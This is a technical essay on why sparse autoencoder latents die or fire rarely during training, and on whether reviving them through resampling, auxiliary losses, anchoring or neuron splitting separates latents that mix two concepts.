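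Attention outputs have far more dead latents at every setting, but effective dimension can't fully explain how many latents die. At an L0 of 32, the residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective dimension, yet 46% of latents are dead in one and 0.3% in the other. Wang and colleagues say the causal mechanism is unresolved.

One remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, starts all latents in the directions where the data vary most. At an L0 of 50 on layer 15's attention output, it cut the number of dead latents from 16,144 to 4. Starting the latents in a random subspace of the same size made training worse, so the choice of directions matters.

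In most of these settings, fewer latents die when more are allowed to be active. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports the same pattern for SAEs on text embeddings from Google's Gemini, where the share of dead latents fell from 29% to 14% to 4% as $K$ rose from 64 to 128 to 256. A larger $K$ gives each latent a better chance of entering the top $K$ and getting its first gradient.

### What a count of dead latents reveals

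Adding the same large vector to every activation in a dataset leaves the concepts unchanged, and an SAE could absorb the vector into its offset and reach the same loss as before. But the addition raises $\gamma$, and most latents may then start out dead and stay dead. The number of latents that die for this reason therefore doesn't indicate whether the data still contain concepts to separate.

ESM3 shows that they can. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a latent that detected them with an F1 score above 0.7.

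| Latents | Without centring | With centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The centred SAE with 2,048 latents found more of these concepts than the uncentred one with 8,192. The uncentred SAE still had many concepts left to find, but its dead latents received no gradient that could train them to represent those concepts.

For the puzzle of mixed latents, the more direct test is whether the live latents become purer when fewer die. Simon and colleagues scored each latent by the similarity of its most activating inputs, as measured by a separate model. On ESM3, centring doubled the number of latents that scored above 0.5. However, only about 1,400 of the 8,192 latents were alive without centring, and nearly all were alive with it, so the share of live latents with a high score fell to about a third of what it was. Many of the additional latents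 may be rare or poorly trained, so these counts can't show whether the original ones became purer.

On artificial data with known concepts and $\gamma = 40$, centring raised the average cosine between a concept and its best-matching latent from 0.38 to 0.97. But the uncentred SAE had hardly found the concepts at all, since the best of 100 random directions in this 50-dimensional space would reach about 0.35. An even mixture of two perpendicular concepts would have a cosine of 0.71 with each, so this isn't a case of separate concepts sharing a latent.

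Wang and colleagues come closer to a direct test. They compared an ordinary SAE with one that used their initialisation, and rated 100 randomly chosen latents without knowing which SAE each came from. The scale ran from 1, for no discernible pattern in the activating examples, to 5, for a clear pattern without exceptions. Ratings didn't differ significantly between the two SAEs. If latents mixed concepts mainly because dead latents left the SAE too narrow, ratings should have been higher in the SAE where almost all latents were alive. But with only 100 latents, the comparison could easily have missed a drop of ten percentage points in the share of mixed ones, and the scale doesn't distinguish two clear concepts from general noise.

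### Latents that die during training

A good starting point doesn't guarantee that latents stay alive. The gradient for the encoder row shows why. Let $r'$ be the residual that the other latents leave, so that $r = r' - zv$. For a column of length one, the factor in brackets becomes

$$\lambda + 2z - 2\,r' \cdot v$$

If this factor is positive, gradient descent lowers the latent's pre-activation on that input. When a latent's column doesn't yet match anything, $r' \cdot v$ is near zero on average, so the factor is usually positive and each firing makes the next one less likely. Meanwhile, the column moves towards the residuals of the inputs on which the latent fires. The latent survives if its column becomes useful before its encoder shuts it off, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves less time for this to happen.

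Strong penalties also kill useful latents, since even a pure latent for a concept of strength $m$ stops activating once $\lambda$ reaches $2m$. Simon and colleagues trained a ReLU SAE on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, with centring and no dead latents at the start. At the strongest L1 penalty they tried, about 80% of the latents died. Lowering $K$ during training can have the same effect in a TopK SAE. The concepts these latents could represent are still in the data, but representing them no longer lowers the loss.

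Bricken and colleagues list other conditions that increase the number of dead latents, including a high learning rate, small batches, repeated data and long training. A single large step can push a latent's pre-activations below zero on every input, after which no gradient raises them again. Gao and colleagues noticed fewer dead latents when they reduced the learning rate of an SAE they had already trained.

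Adam, the optimiser usually used to train SAEs, can also make it harder for a silent latent to recover. It steps along a running average of past gradients, divided by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the common decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, the first average fades within tens of steps and the second over thousands. When a latent stops firing, the first average moves it roughly nine more steps' worth in the direction that silenced it. If the latent fires again after a very long silence, both averages are close to zero, and its first update is about three times the normal size, which can silence it again.

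SparseAdam, a variant of Adam, updates a latent's weights and moving averages only when the latent has a nonzero gradient. In SAEs with a million latents on Llama's attention outputs, Wang and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1% by combining SparseAdam with their initialisation. The initialisation alone had left many latents dead at that size.

### Latents that almost never fire

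Early SAEs also had many latents that were nearly dead. Bricken and colleagues found that latents often fell into two groups by how frequently they fired. In one SAE, latents in one group typically fired on about one token in a hundred thousand, and those in the other on about one in ten million. Almost all latents in the group that fired more often were interpretable, and almost none in the other group were.

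In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda (2023) trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on another one-layer model. None of the latents were fully dead, but about 60% fired on fewer than one token in ten thousand. Of these rare latents, 97.5% had encoder rows with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average row, and a single input activated 95% of them. Their decoder columns didn't share a direction. In a second SAE trained with a different random seed, the average encoder row pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.96), but Nanda couldn't find a meaning for this direction. Removing the whole group barely changed how well the language model performed when using the SAE's reconstruction.

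A commenter on Nanda's post suggests that these latents are still dying. If a latent is useless, training pushes it to fire as rarely as possible, and there may be one direction that keeps a latent from firing on almost all the data. All useless latents would then converge on that direction. The process gradually slows because a latent changes only when it fires. When Nanda forced the rows to be perpendicular to the shared direction, a new group formed around another one, which also fits this explanation. Bricken and colleagues had likewise found that longer training killed more of the latents in this group.

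Anthropic's February 2024 update reported that the rows put almost all their weight on neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. After the SAE subtracts its offset, these neurons have a steady nonzero value, so weights of the opposite sign work like an additional negative bias. This constant part of the pre-activation also silences latents in the outlier study, but there it does so from the start, whereas here it builds up during training and silences latents that never developed a useful column.

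Latents that fire very rarely do get a gradient, unlike strictly dead latents, but it mostly pushes them to stop firing. They also make the usual count of dead latents misleading, because a latent that fires once in a hundred thousand tokens fires about a hundred times in a sample of ten million and so counts as alive even if it contributes nothing. The rarely firing latents that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to poor local minima could be in a similar state. Gao and colleagues found no separate low-frequency group in their TopK SAEs, although their auxiliary loss acted on any latent that had not fired for ten million tokens.

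### What recent practice has changed

In 2023, the usual response was to restart dead latents during training. Later recipes try to keep latents from dying. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, like Gao and colleagues', initializes each latent's encoder row as a copy of its decoder column. With the biases at zero, a latent then fires only on inputs that have a positive dot product with its column, so its first contributions tend to reduce the error. Anthropic's recipe also raises the L1 penalty from zero over the first 5% of training, which gives columns time to become useful. Hardly any latents were dead at the end of training, so Anthropic stopped restarting them.

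Anthropic's January 2025 recipe sets each latent's bias so that about 10,000 latents fire on a typical input at the start of training, whatever the width of the SAE, and raises the sparsity penalty over the whole run. Simon and colleagues point out that choosing biases this way also compensates for the constant part of the pre-activation. Bricken and colleagues started the offset used for explicit centring at the geometric median in 2023, but both later Anthropic recipes start it at zero.

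The 2025 recipe also adds a small penalty whenever a latent's pre-activation $u$ falls short of its threshold $\theta$:

$$\lambda_P\,\max(0,\ \theta - u)\,\|v\|$$

Anthropic found this penalty extremely helpful in reducing dead latents. On an input where a latent is silent, the penalty's gradient for that latent's encoder row is $-\lambda_P \|v\|\,x$, which doesn't vanish. Averaged over all inputs, this gradient turns a dead latent's row towards the mean activation $\mu$. The direction of the push is the same for every dead latent, though its strength can differ, and it doesn't depend on the residual. The penalty can therefore make a dead latent fire again, but it doesn't steer that latent towards a concept that a mixed latent reconstructs badly.

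## What happens when dead latents are revived

Most methods for reviving dead latents choose a direction for each one, unlike the penalty in Anthropic's 2025 recipe. They therefore come close to testing why some latents keep encoding two concepts. If a mixed latent persists only because no live latent is available to take over one of its concepts, reviving dead latents should separate those concepts. Whether it does depends on where the revived latents end up pointing.

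### How each method steers a dead latent

Resampling is the oldest of these methods. Anthropic's 2023 procedure runs at four points in training, after 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 steps:

1. Find the latents that haven't fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
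4. Set the latent's decoder column to that input, rescaled to length one.
5. Point the encoder row in the same direction, at a fifth of the average length of the live rows, and set the bias to zero.
6. Reset the optimiser's running averages for these weights.

Because the encoder row is short, the latent fires only weakly at first, which limits the disturbance to the rest of the SAE. The procedure draws an input based on reconstruction error, but it copies the whole input into the new column, including any concepts the SAE already reconstructs well.

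*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) uses a variant that draws inputs uniformly, regardless of their loss, and sets the column to the residual instead of the input. It rescales every residual to length one, so a tiny residual can determine a new latent's direction as easily as a large one.

Ghost gradients, which Anthropic introduced in January 2024, add a term to the loss instead of resetting weights. The SAE runs a second time on each input, using only the latents that haven't fired for two million tokens. This run replaces the ReLU with an exponential function, so every dead latent has a positive activation and a nonzero gradient. The method scales the combined output to half the length of the residual and measures the squared distance between the two. It then rescales this distance to match the ordinary reconstruction error and adds it to the loss. Every input's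 residual therefore contributes to the gradient of every dead latent.

The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues is more selective. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) writes it out for transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output instead of copying its input. On each input, the method picks the dead latents with the largest pre-activations and decodes them with their ordinary columns. This gives an estimate $\hat{e}$ of the residual $e$, and the loss gains the term

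$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

A dead latent thus learns from the residuals of the inputs to which it already responds more strongly than other dead latents do.

The revival loss in *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) trains each dead latent to reconstruct, by itself, the whole input that gives it the highest pre-activation in the current batch. The loss does not use the residual, so the live latents may already reconstruct that input perfectly.

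Anthropic's January 2025 recipe has no target of this kind. Its starting biases, slowly rising sparsity penalty and small penalty on latents that fall short of their firing thresholds all help latents to fire, but none depends on the residual. The threshold penalty has a weight of only 3 × 10⁻⁶, because it acts on every input where a latent is inactive, and most latents are inactive on nearly all inputs. Once a latent fires, the residuals of the inputs it happens to fire on determine what it learns.

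### A derivation: what the residual teaches

The two-concept example shows where a residual-based target leads. What follows is a calculation from the SAE equations, not an experimental result.

Suppose latent 1 covers A and B along their bisector. Whatever the cosine $c$ between the directions $a$ and $b$, its best output on either concept is the midpoint $(a+b)/2$. The residuals are

$$\text{on A: } \frac{a-b}{2}, \qquad \text{on B: } \frac{b-a}{2}$$

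They point in opposite directions, so a latent that can't go negative can fit only one of them. If it fits the one on A, its column points along $a - b$, the difference between the two concepts, rather than along either concept. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular, the column has a cosine of 0.71 with $a$ and −0.71 with $b$, so it is as mixed as latent 1 by the polysemanticity score of Mencattini and colleagues.

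The auxiliary loss has the same result. If a dead latent has activations $z_A$ and $z_B$ on the two concepts, and the concepts are equally common, the pull on its column is proportional to $(z_A - z_B)(a - b)$, apart from a term that only shortens the column. This pull is zero when $z_A = z_B$. Otherwise, the column turns towards $a - b$ if $z_A$ is larger and towards $b - a$ if $z_B$ is larger.

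With the new latent in place, the SAE rebuilds A from two parts:

$$a = \frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

On B, only latent 1 fires, and the output is still the midpoint. Revival has halved the total error and reduced the number of dead latents by one, but latent 1 still fires on both concepts.

Training then continues, and the remaining error on B pulls latent 1's column towards $b$. For perpendicular concepts, the error reaches zero in any arrangement of this form, where $\kappa$ is any number from zero upwards:

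| | Activation on A | Activation on B | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | $\kappa$ | 1 | $b$ |
| Latent 2 | $\sqrt{1+\kappa^2}$ | 0 | $(a - \kappa b)/\sqrt{1+\kappa^2}$ |

At $\kappa = 0$ the latents are pure. At any other value, latent 1 fires on A as well as on B, and latent 2 cancels the unwanted $b$. Latent 1's decoder column is exactly $b$ for every $\kappa$, so a purity measure based on these columns would give it a perfect score even when it is multimodal in the strict sense.

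The starting direction affects where in this family training stops. I solved the equations numerically for plain gradient descent with no sparsity penalty and room for both latents to fire. Latent 1 starts with a row and column of length one along the bisector, and latent 2 starts with a column of length one and a row a fifth as long. $\kappa$ settles at roughly 0.7 if latent 2 starts along the residual on A, and at roughly 0.3 if it starts along A itself, as in Anthropic's resampling. Starting along A leaves less mixing but doesn't remove it.

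Real inputs complicate this comparison because they contain other concepts. If an input contains A and nine other perpendicular concepts of equal strength, the input's cosine with $a$ is 0.32. If the SAE reconstructs the other nine perfectly, the residual's cosine with $a$ is 0.71. Copying the input avoids the contrast with B but includes the other concepts in that input.

### Why L1 can finish the split and TopK may not

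An L1 penalty with columns of length one charges the arrangement in the table $\kappa + \sqrt{1+\kappa^2}$ for each input that contains A.

| $\kappa$ | Total activation on A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 |
| 0.7 | 1.92 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 |
| 0 | 1.00 |

Every small reduction in $\kappa$ lowers the penalty and leaves the error at zero, so gradient descent can keep reducing $\kappa$ until the concepts are separated. The same holds for overlapping concepts, although the final part of the descent is shallower, with a slope of $1 - c$ at $\kappa = 0$.

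TopK has no such slope. If $K$ is larger than the SAE needs for an input, every value of $\kappa$ gives the same loss, so nothing moves the latents towards $\kappa = 0$. If other concepts could use the places, the pair wastes one on every input with A, and a pure pair would have a lower loss. But a small reduction in $\kappa$ doesn't free that place. Latent 1 first has to fall out of the top $K$ on A, and until it does, the gradient doesn't reflect the benefit of freeing the place.

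If $K$ is so small that only one of the two latents can fire on A, and latent 2 is the one that fires, it has to reconstruct A alone, so its column changes from $a - b$ to $a$. Revival under TopK should therefore separate concepts more reliably when $K$ leaves little room for extra latents to fire, provided $K$ isn't so small that this alone encourages mixing.

### What researchers measured after revival

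In 2023, Anthropic found that resampling lowered the total loss and produced more latents in the frequency range where almost all latents were interpretable. It worked better than either no resampling or restarting dead latents with random weights, so the choice of direction matters. It also caused sudden spikes in the loss, and training diverged when the resets came too often. Firing frequency is only a stand-in for interpretability, and a latent that encodes two unrelated concepts can easily fall in the same frequency range.

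Tang and colleagues tested whether resampling dead latents helps SAEs escape the partial minima described in their theory. They trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for 30,000 steps of 4,096 activations each. The run that resampled dead latents after the first 5,000 steps ended with a lower loss than the standard run. They take this as evidence that resampling helps training escape spurious minima.

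Almost any use of additional live latents would be expected to lower the loss. A revived latent could capture a concept that had no latent, refine an existing one, or represent a common combination, and each of these would reduce the error without changing any mixed latent. The reported results are loss curves, with no count of latents that encode two concepts before and after revival. They show that the standard run had not reached the lowest available loss, but not that mixed latents were the reason.

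The evidence for the auxiliary loss also doesn't show whether old latents become purer or the SAE just captures new concepts. Gao and colleagues report that reconstruction is substantially worse when most latents die, and they measure the benefit of their countermeasures in reconstruction error and dead latents. On artificial data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a version of the auxiliary loss adapted to Matryoshka SAEs left fewer latents dead, especially at low L0, and also gave better SAEs. Because the concepts in that data are known, this result is better evidence about the latents than a loss curve is, but it still doesn't separate the two effects.

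Researchers used ghost gradients only briefly. Anthropic first found that they left few latents dead, often none, and that the resulting SAEs did at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of live latents. The extra run roughly doubled the computation. Researchers who later tried the method on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters found that it usually did worse than resampling, until they multiplied the extra loss by the share of latents that were dead. Without that correction, a single dead latent gets a far larger update than one among thousands, because the dead latents' combined output has a fixed length.

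According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, a bug made the code treat all latents as dead for the first part of training. Removing the bug made the training loss worse, so ghost gradients may have helped partly by giving every latent a better start, not only by reviving dead ones.

By March 2024, after other changes to its training, Anthropic no longer saw meaningful improvements from several of its earlier interventions. In April, it reported that neither resampling nor ghost gradients lowered the loss under its new recipe, which left under 1% of latents dead. It suggested that resampling "low value" latents might still help. If SAEs trained this way still have mixed latents, latent death can't be the reason, although the SAE may still be too narrow. Anthropic chose the recipe based on its loss and didn't report how many latents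 encoded two concepts.

### Feature anchoring

Tang and colleagues also propose feature anchoring, which steers latents towards known concepts. It takes $k$ directions that a researcher already trusts and penalizes the squared distance between them and the SAE's first $k$ encoder rows and decoder columns. The penalty acts directly on the weights, so its gradient reaches even latents that never fire. It also pulls each anchored latent towards a single concept, rather than towards the difference between two concepts, as a residual would.

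On the synthetic benchmark described earlier, the SAEs received 100 of the 1,000 true concept directions as anchors.

| SAE | Recovered without anchors | Recovered with anchors |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% |
| ReLU | 0% | 0% |

Some of the gain comes from the anchored concepts themselves. A plain TopK SAE would already have recovered about 85 of 100 randomly chosen concepts, so anchoring the other 15 adds up to 1.5 percentage points. The measured gain is 2.7 points, so at least 1.2 points, or about 12 concepts, come from unanchored concepts. For BatchTopK, the remainder is about three points. Anchoring may therefore help somewhat beyond the anchored latents, but the effect isn't consistent. In the separate test at $K = 64$, recovery fell slightly with anchors, from 93.9% to 93.4%.

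The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none of the concepts, so the penalty evidently didn't hold the first 100 rows close to their anchors. If it had, those SAEs would have recovered at least 10%. In a further test, Tang and colleagues report 85.5% recovery for an anchored ReLU SAE with the same number of concepts, but an average best cosine of only 0.292. If 85.5% of concepts were above the usual threshold of 0.9, the average would be at least 0.77, so the recovery figure must rest on a much lower threshold or an error.

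The results on real data look more dramatic. Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on ImageNet photographs embedded by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They used the average embedding of each image class as a stand-in for a true concept, and gave the SAEs 30 of these averages as anchors. Recovery rose from 0% to 24.13% for both TopK and BatchTopK, and from 0% to 24.45% for Matryoshka.

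The 30 anchors make up only 3% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so most of the 24% of classes recovered were not anchors. But two different SAE designs got exactly the same score, which suggests that the anchors determined it. Average embeddings of different classes can be very similar, so a latent fixed at the average for one dog breed may pass the threshold for many others. The 30 anchored latents could then account for the whole 24% even if the other 16,354 had learned nothing. Scoring the 30 anchor directions alone, without an SAE, would show whether they do.

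Tang and colleagues show examples that bear on mixing. With anchors, one latent responds to African grey parrots, another to American black bears and a third to digital clocks. Without anchors, one latent responds to dishwashers, file cabinets and chests, and another to slot machines, scoreboards and televisions. Tang and colleagues label the last two "Various Boxes" and "Various Screens", which are broad concepts, so these latents don't clearly meet the definition of multimodal. The first three also match ImageNet classes, which were used as the anchors.

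### Other optimisers and schedules

Some practitioners report that replacing Adam with Muon or Signum, two optimisers that even out the sizes of updates, also fixes dead latents and cuts training time by about half. Others start with a large $K$ and lower it steadily, so that more latents receive gradients early on. Another remedy is a small penalty on how much the latents' average pre-activations differ from each other, which counteracts the constant part of the pre-activation much as mean-centring does. These reports cover dead latents, reconstruction error and speed, but not multimodality. The best evidence that a falling $K$ affects purity is the comparison in *Sparse but Wrong*, where lowering L0 to its correct value gave correct latents and raising it to that value did not.

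A revived latent may also need time to learn, because latents that rarely fire learn slowly. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, correct for this in a model called BeFOND, which has no encoder and instead searches for the activations on each input. Its learning rule rescales the update to each latent's dictionary column according to how often that latent should fire, which they prove gives rare and common concepts the same local learning rate. On artificial data, BeFOND learned more accurate dictionaries and detected rare concepts better than ordinary SAEs, and it needed fewer training samples than versions without this rescaling.

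On Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND's scores kept improving as the width rose from 16 thousand to 524 thousand latents, while those of the other SAEs largely levelled off. One of the two tests measures whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. This depends on separate concepts having separate latents, so the test measures mixing more directly than reconstruction error does. Additional latents can therefore improve separation when the training method makes better use of them. BeFOND replaces both the encoder and the learning rule, so comparing it with ordinary SAEs can't show which change made the extra latents useful.

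### Copying a mixed latent into a dead slot

One could also overwrite a dead latent with a copy of the mixed latent, instead of fitting it to the residual, and let the two copies diverge. Liu, Wu and Wang (2019), in *Splitting Steepest Descent for Growing Neural Architectures*, developed this idea for neural networks in general. They train a network until it stops improving, replace selected neurons with copies, and train again.

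Their theory includes a test for which neurons to copy. Let $\sigma(\theta, x)$ be the output of a neuron with parameters $\theta$, and let $\Phi$ be the loss as a function of that output. Replacing the neuron with two identical copies at half weight changes nothing. Moving one copy by $\epsilon\delta$ and the other by $-\epsilon\delta$ changes the loss by approximately

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\delta^\top S\,\delta, \qquad S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\Phi'(\sigma(\theta,x))\,\nabla^2_{\theta}\,\sigma(\theta,x)\big]$$

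If the smallest eigenvalue of this splitting matrix $S$ is negative, the split lowers the loss, and the matching eigenvector gives the best direction for the split. Liu and colleagues prove that two equal copies are then enough. If all the eigenvalues are positive, no small split lowers the loss, regardless of the number of copies.

For an SAE latent, the test simplifies. (This is again a derivation.) Where the latent fires, its output is the product of a linear encoder and a decoder column, so $S$ depends only on how inputs and residuals vary together:

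$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[s\,x\,r^\top\big]$$

As before, $s$ is 1 if the latent fires and 0 otherwise, and $r$ is the residual. If we ignore the bias, the smallest eigenvalue of $S$ is −2 times the largest singular value of $C$, so it is negative unless $C$ is zero.

For a latent halfway between A and B, each present with probability $p$, the formula gives

$$C = \frac{p}{2}(a-b)(a-b)^\top, \qquad \lambda_{\min}(S) = -2p(1-c)$$

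That is minus twice the error a complete split would remove. The split therefore passes the test for any two distinct directions, including strongly overlapping ones for which the mixed latent and a dead latent form a true local minimum. This time $a - b$ is the direction along which the two copies separate, one moving towards A and the other towards B. If the concepts are perpendicular, the copies can follow the path in the earlier table of two live copies, where the error falls steadily to zero.

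The method can stall at a fairly high loss once no neuron has a negative eigenvalue. *Steepest Descent Neural Architecture Optimization* (2020) addresses this by allowing copies with negative weights. Such copies shouldn't often be necessary for an SAE latent, because the positive and negative eigenvalues of its $S$ come in matching pairs and vanish only together.

The test can also pick out latents that aren't multimodal. Suppose a pure latent for A often fires on inputs that also contain a concept with no latent of its own. Inputs and residuals then vary together, $C$ isn't zero, and the copies may separate into "A alone" and "A with the other concept". Such a split lowers the loss, but the new latent is a composite. To tell these cases apart, one would have to check whether the original latent's inputs form two unrelated groups along the direction of the split.

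How to copy a latent also depends on the sparsity rule. Under L1 with decoder columns of length one, halving the encoder row and bias of both copies leaves the output and the penalty unchanged. Under TopK, the copies take up two of the $K$ places whenever they are active, so $K$ would have to be larger until they separate. The theory covers only small changes to smooth functions, so it applies to a ReLU latent only until some input crosses the latent's threshold.

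### A direct test

An experiment could compare these kinds of revival from the same starting point. It would begin with an SAE that has many dead latents and a set of live latents that meet the three conditions for multimodality. For each one, the researchers would need held-out inputs with A but not B, and with B but not A, and simple classifiers to supply directions for the two concepts. They would then continue training from one checkpoint, on the same data in the same order, in five versions:

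- one with no change;
- one that restarts dead latents along residuals;
- one that restarts them along whole inputs;
- one that copies each mixed latent into a dead slot and nudges the copies apart along the splitting direction;
- one that installs a hand-made split, with one latent for A and one for B based on the classifiers.

A sixth version should copy latents that encode a single concept, to show how often copies drift apart for other reasons. The experiment would mainly measure how often each original latent still fires on A alone and on B alone, and would also record the loss and L0. If 5% of mixed latents separated without help and 30% did after copying, about 35 latents in each group would be enough to detect the difference 80% of the time.

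| Result | Likely reason the mixture persisted |
|---|---|
| The hand-made split has a higher loss after training | The loss favours the mixture |
| The hand-made split has a lower loss, and restarted latents also separate the concepts | Too few latents were live |
| The hand-made split has a lower loss, and only copies separate the concepts | Revived latents started in the wrong directions |
| The hand-made split has a lower loss, but neither restarts nor copies separate the concepts | Training can't reach the split from any of these starting points |

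Running all versions with both L1 and TopK would test the prediction that a restarted latent ends up encoding a difference more often under TopK with spare capacity. Researchers would have to check both when each latent fires and what its decoder column represents, because the derivation allows a latent to fire on both concepts even if its column represents only one. Artificial data with known concepts would be the easiest place to start, because researchers would not have to identify mixed latents by hand.
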